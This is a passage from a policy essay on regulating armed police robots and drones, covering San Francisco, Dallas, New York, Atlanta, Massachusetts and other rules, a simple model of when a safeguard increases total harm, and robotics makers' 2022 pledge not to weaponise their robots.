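Some indirect evidence supports the first premise. When San Diego's police wanted a remotely operable armoured vehicle that can break through walls and release gas, they promised that no camera footage would go to the cloud. Garrick's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* reports that the city's privacy board approved the vehicle and that one council member said he would not have voted for it otherwise. A safeguard can therefore win votes, though this one may have been a good safeguard.

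San Francisco's policy comes closer to false reassurance. The ACLU of Northern California called its list of authorising officers a "perfunctory check" that left the police with full power to kill by remote control. Eight supervisors still voted for the policy. But the reassurance lasted only a week once the public noticed, and nobody has shown that the list changed any supervisor's vote.

The usual reply is that police will deploy robots anyway, so a stop can only reduce the harm. Whether this works depends on how good the stop is. Suppose it prevents a fraction r of the harm each robot would cause, and its presence increases the number of robots by a fraction g. Total harm rises if

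(1 + g)(1 − r) > 1, or g > r/(1 − r)

If 100 robots would injure ten people a year without a stop, a stop that prevents 30 per cent of injuries would reduce the total to seven. Adding about 43 robots with the same stop would bring it back to ten. If the stop prevented only 5 per cent of injuries, about five extra robots would be enough. If it prevented 80 per cent, the fleet would have to grow to five times its size.

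The objection is therefore strong against a token switch but weak against an effective one. The calculation leaves out the possible benefits of extra robots, such as keeping officers away from bombs, and nobody has measured g.

The reply is convincing for unarmed robots, which police already use in large numbers. San Francisco's police flew drones about 1,122 times between January and August 2025, including training flights. The reply is much less convincing for armed robots, because it makes no sense to assume that police will have them anyway when a council can still refuse them. San Francisco and Oakland both dropped plans for lethal robots under public pressure.

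### Bans, limits, warrants and public votes

A ban on arming robots is the simplest alternative to relying on a switch. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* recommended as a model a New York City bill of March 2021 that would have barred police from using armed robots, or from using any robot in a way substantially likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The organisation also wants a complete ban, in policing as well as war, on weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

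New York still had no such law in 2026, when another council member planned a similar bill. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* reports that police department policy already forbids arming robots. A future commissioner could presumably change that policy without asking the council. The new bill would cover any likely physical injury but would not apply to drones.

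The digital-rights group EFF considers San Francisco's ban too narrow because it covers only ground robots and only deadly force. In June 2026 it called for rules that cover drones and forbid pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions. One reason was a company's plan to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools that autumn. The drones would crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him. EFF objects that the demonstrations it has seen use stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who fires at a drone may hit children fleeing behind it.

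A law against "weapons on robots" needs careful wording. Bomb squads fire devices called disrupters at suspected bombs to disable them, and San Francisco's police list two that attach to a robot. The law could forbid these unless it has an exception, but a loosely written exception could let police point a disrupter at a person.

*‘Robots with guns’* (Abusaid, 2026) describes a proposal in Atlanta to stop police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. The council debated it on 19 October, and *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that the measure, called the H.A.L.T. Act, prohibits armed robots. If the final text follows the proposal as Abusaid describes it, the ban is narrower than that, and its wording would not cover a robot like the one in Dallas, which humans controlled throughout.

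A Massachusetts bill, the Responsible Robotics Act, would prohibit making, selling or using armed robots, and using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* explains that police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat. Police would have to report periodically on that use, and victims of violations could sue. The state House passed the bill 155 to 1. In June 2026 it was in a Senate committee, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July. It is unclear whether the Senate acted by then.

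Other states differ mainly over whether their rules should apply to police. California's legislature passed a bill without opposition in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because it would have limited beneficial police uses. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts that proposal with one in Montana that would also apply to local police. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015 but did not ban less-lethal ones.

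Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published by EFF on 30 November, that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. This is too sweeping, since San Francisco and North Dakota have rules on them, but most of the country does seem to lack such rules.

Warrants limit entry and surveillance, not force. The Massachusetts bill would require one when a robot enters private property, except in an emergency, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. *Police Robots*, a policy framework from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, also covers drones and recommends a warrant for flights over property unless the situation is urgent. A warrant requirement would do little in a siege like the one in Dallas, because police would claim an emergency. Even when a judge allows a robot into a flat, the warrant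 doesn't determine how hard the robot may push the person inside.

Requiring public approval can block a robot altogether. In July 2026 the Minneapolis City Council stopped a free 75-day trial of police drones with a 6–6 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes down drone pilot program for police department* (2026). The police wanted faster responses in a district where the median time was 7 minutes 48 seconds, while residents worried about surveillance. But the requirement is a weaker check where officials defer to police, and the ACLU of Northern California reports that most Californian officials accept police proposals unless campaigners object. San Francisco's voters have since let police adopt many new technologies without the supervisors' approval, according to 48 Hills, although police must still meet the state's reporting duty.

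| Rule | Would it have prevented the Dallas killing? |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robot | Yes, if police had obeyed it |
| Atlanta's proposal on lethal AI without human oversight | No, because officers controlled the robot |
| Massachusetts bill | Perhaps not, because of its exception for imminent threats |
| Warrant before a robot enters private property | No, because of the emergency |
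| Public approval of equipment and its uses | Only if officials had ruled out this use beforehand |

Even supporters of armed police robots have reason to want rules. The Policing Project argues that an accident with an unregulated armed robot could turn the public against all police robots, including those used for search and rescue. A workable starting point is to ban lethal weapons on robots and drones, require advance approval for less-lethal ones, and keep a narrow exception for bomb disposal. Police would lose an option that they have used once in the United States, as far as the public record shows. In a situation like the one in Dallas, an officer could die because police lacked that option, and a city that adopts the ban should admit this.

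### The makers' pledge

In October 2022, nearly two months before San Francisco's first vote, six robotics companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) prints the letter and lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The companies also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

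The letter contains a broad exception that police could use. The companies wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. A bomb-disposal robot that police had owned for years would arguably count as existing technology, so the pledge might not have covered the robot in Dallas. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, had already built a rifle-carrying robot dog for the military, according to the ACLU of Florida.

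The signatories have a commercial interest in these limits. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told the press in 2021 that robots would succeed commercially only if people did not fear harm from them. That interest makes the pledge more believable while armed robots are unpopular, but could weaken if police began to pay well for them. Boston Dynamics has also asked for binding rules, and its representatives testified for the Massachusetts legislation in July 2025.

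A company can also change its mind. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed the drone maker Skydio, which did not sign the later pledge, among companies with similar restrictions on weapons. EFF reports that by June 2026 Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, was calling it "misguided" for a company to ban customers from particular uses. He was answering a question about the military, but Skydio also supplies many police forces, and EFF takes his answer as a sign that the company won't restrict them either.

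Enforcing such promises raises the problem of the maker's switch again. The ACLU of Florida reports that Boston Dynamics has said it will revoke the licence of any customer that arms its robots. If revoking a licence also disables the robot, the company can stop a police force from misusing it, but it can also put pressure on a force that is merely a difficult customer. The purchase contract should therefore define what counts as a weapon, explicitly exempt bomb disrupters, and let the force appeal to an outside arbitrator before the maker disables a robot. The maker should be able to skip that step only when a robot is about to hurt somebody.
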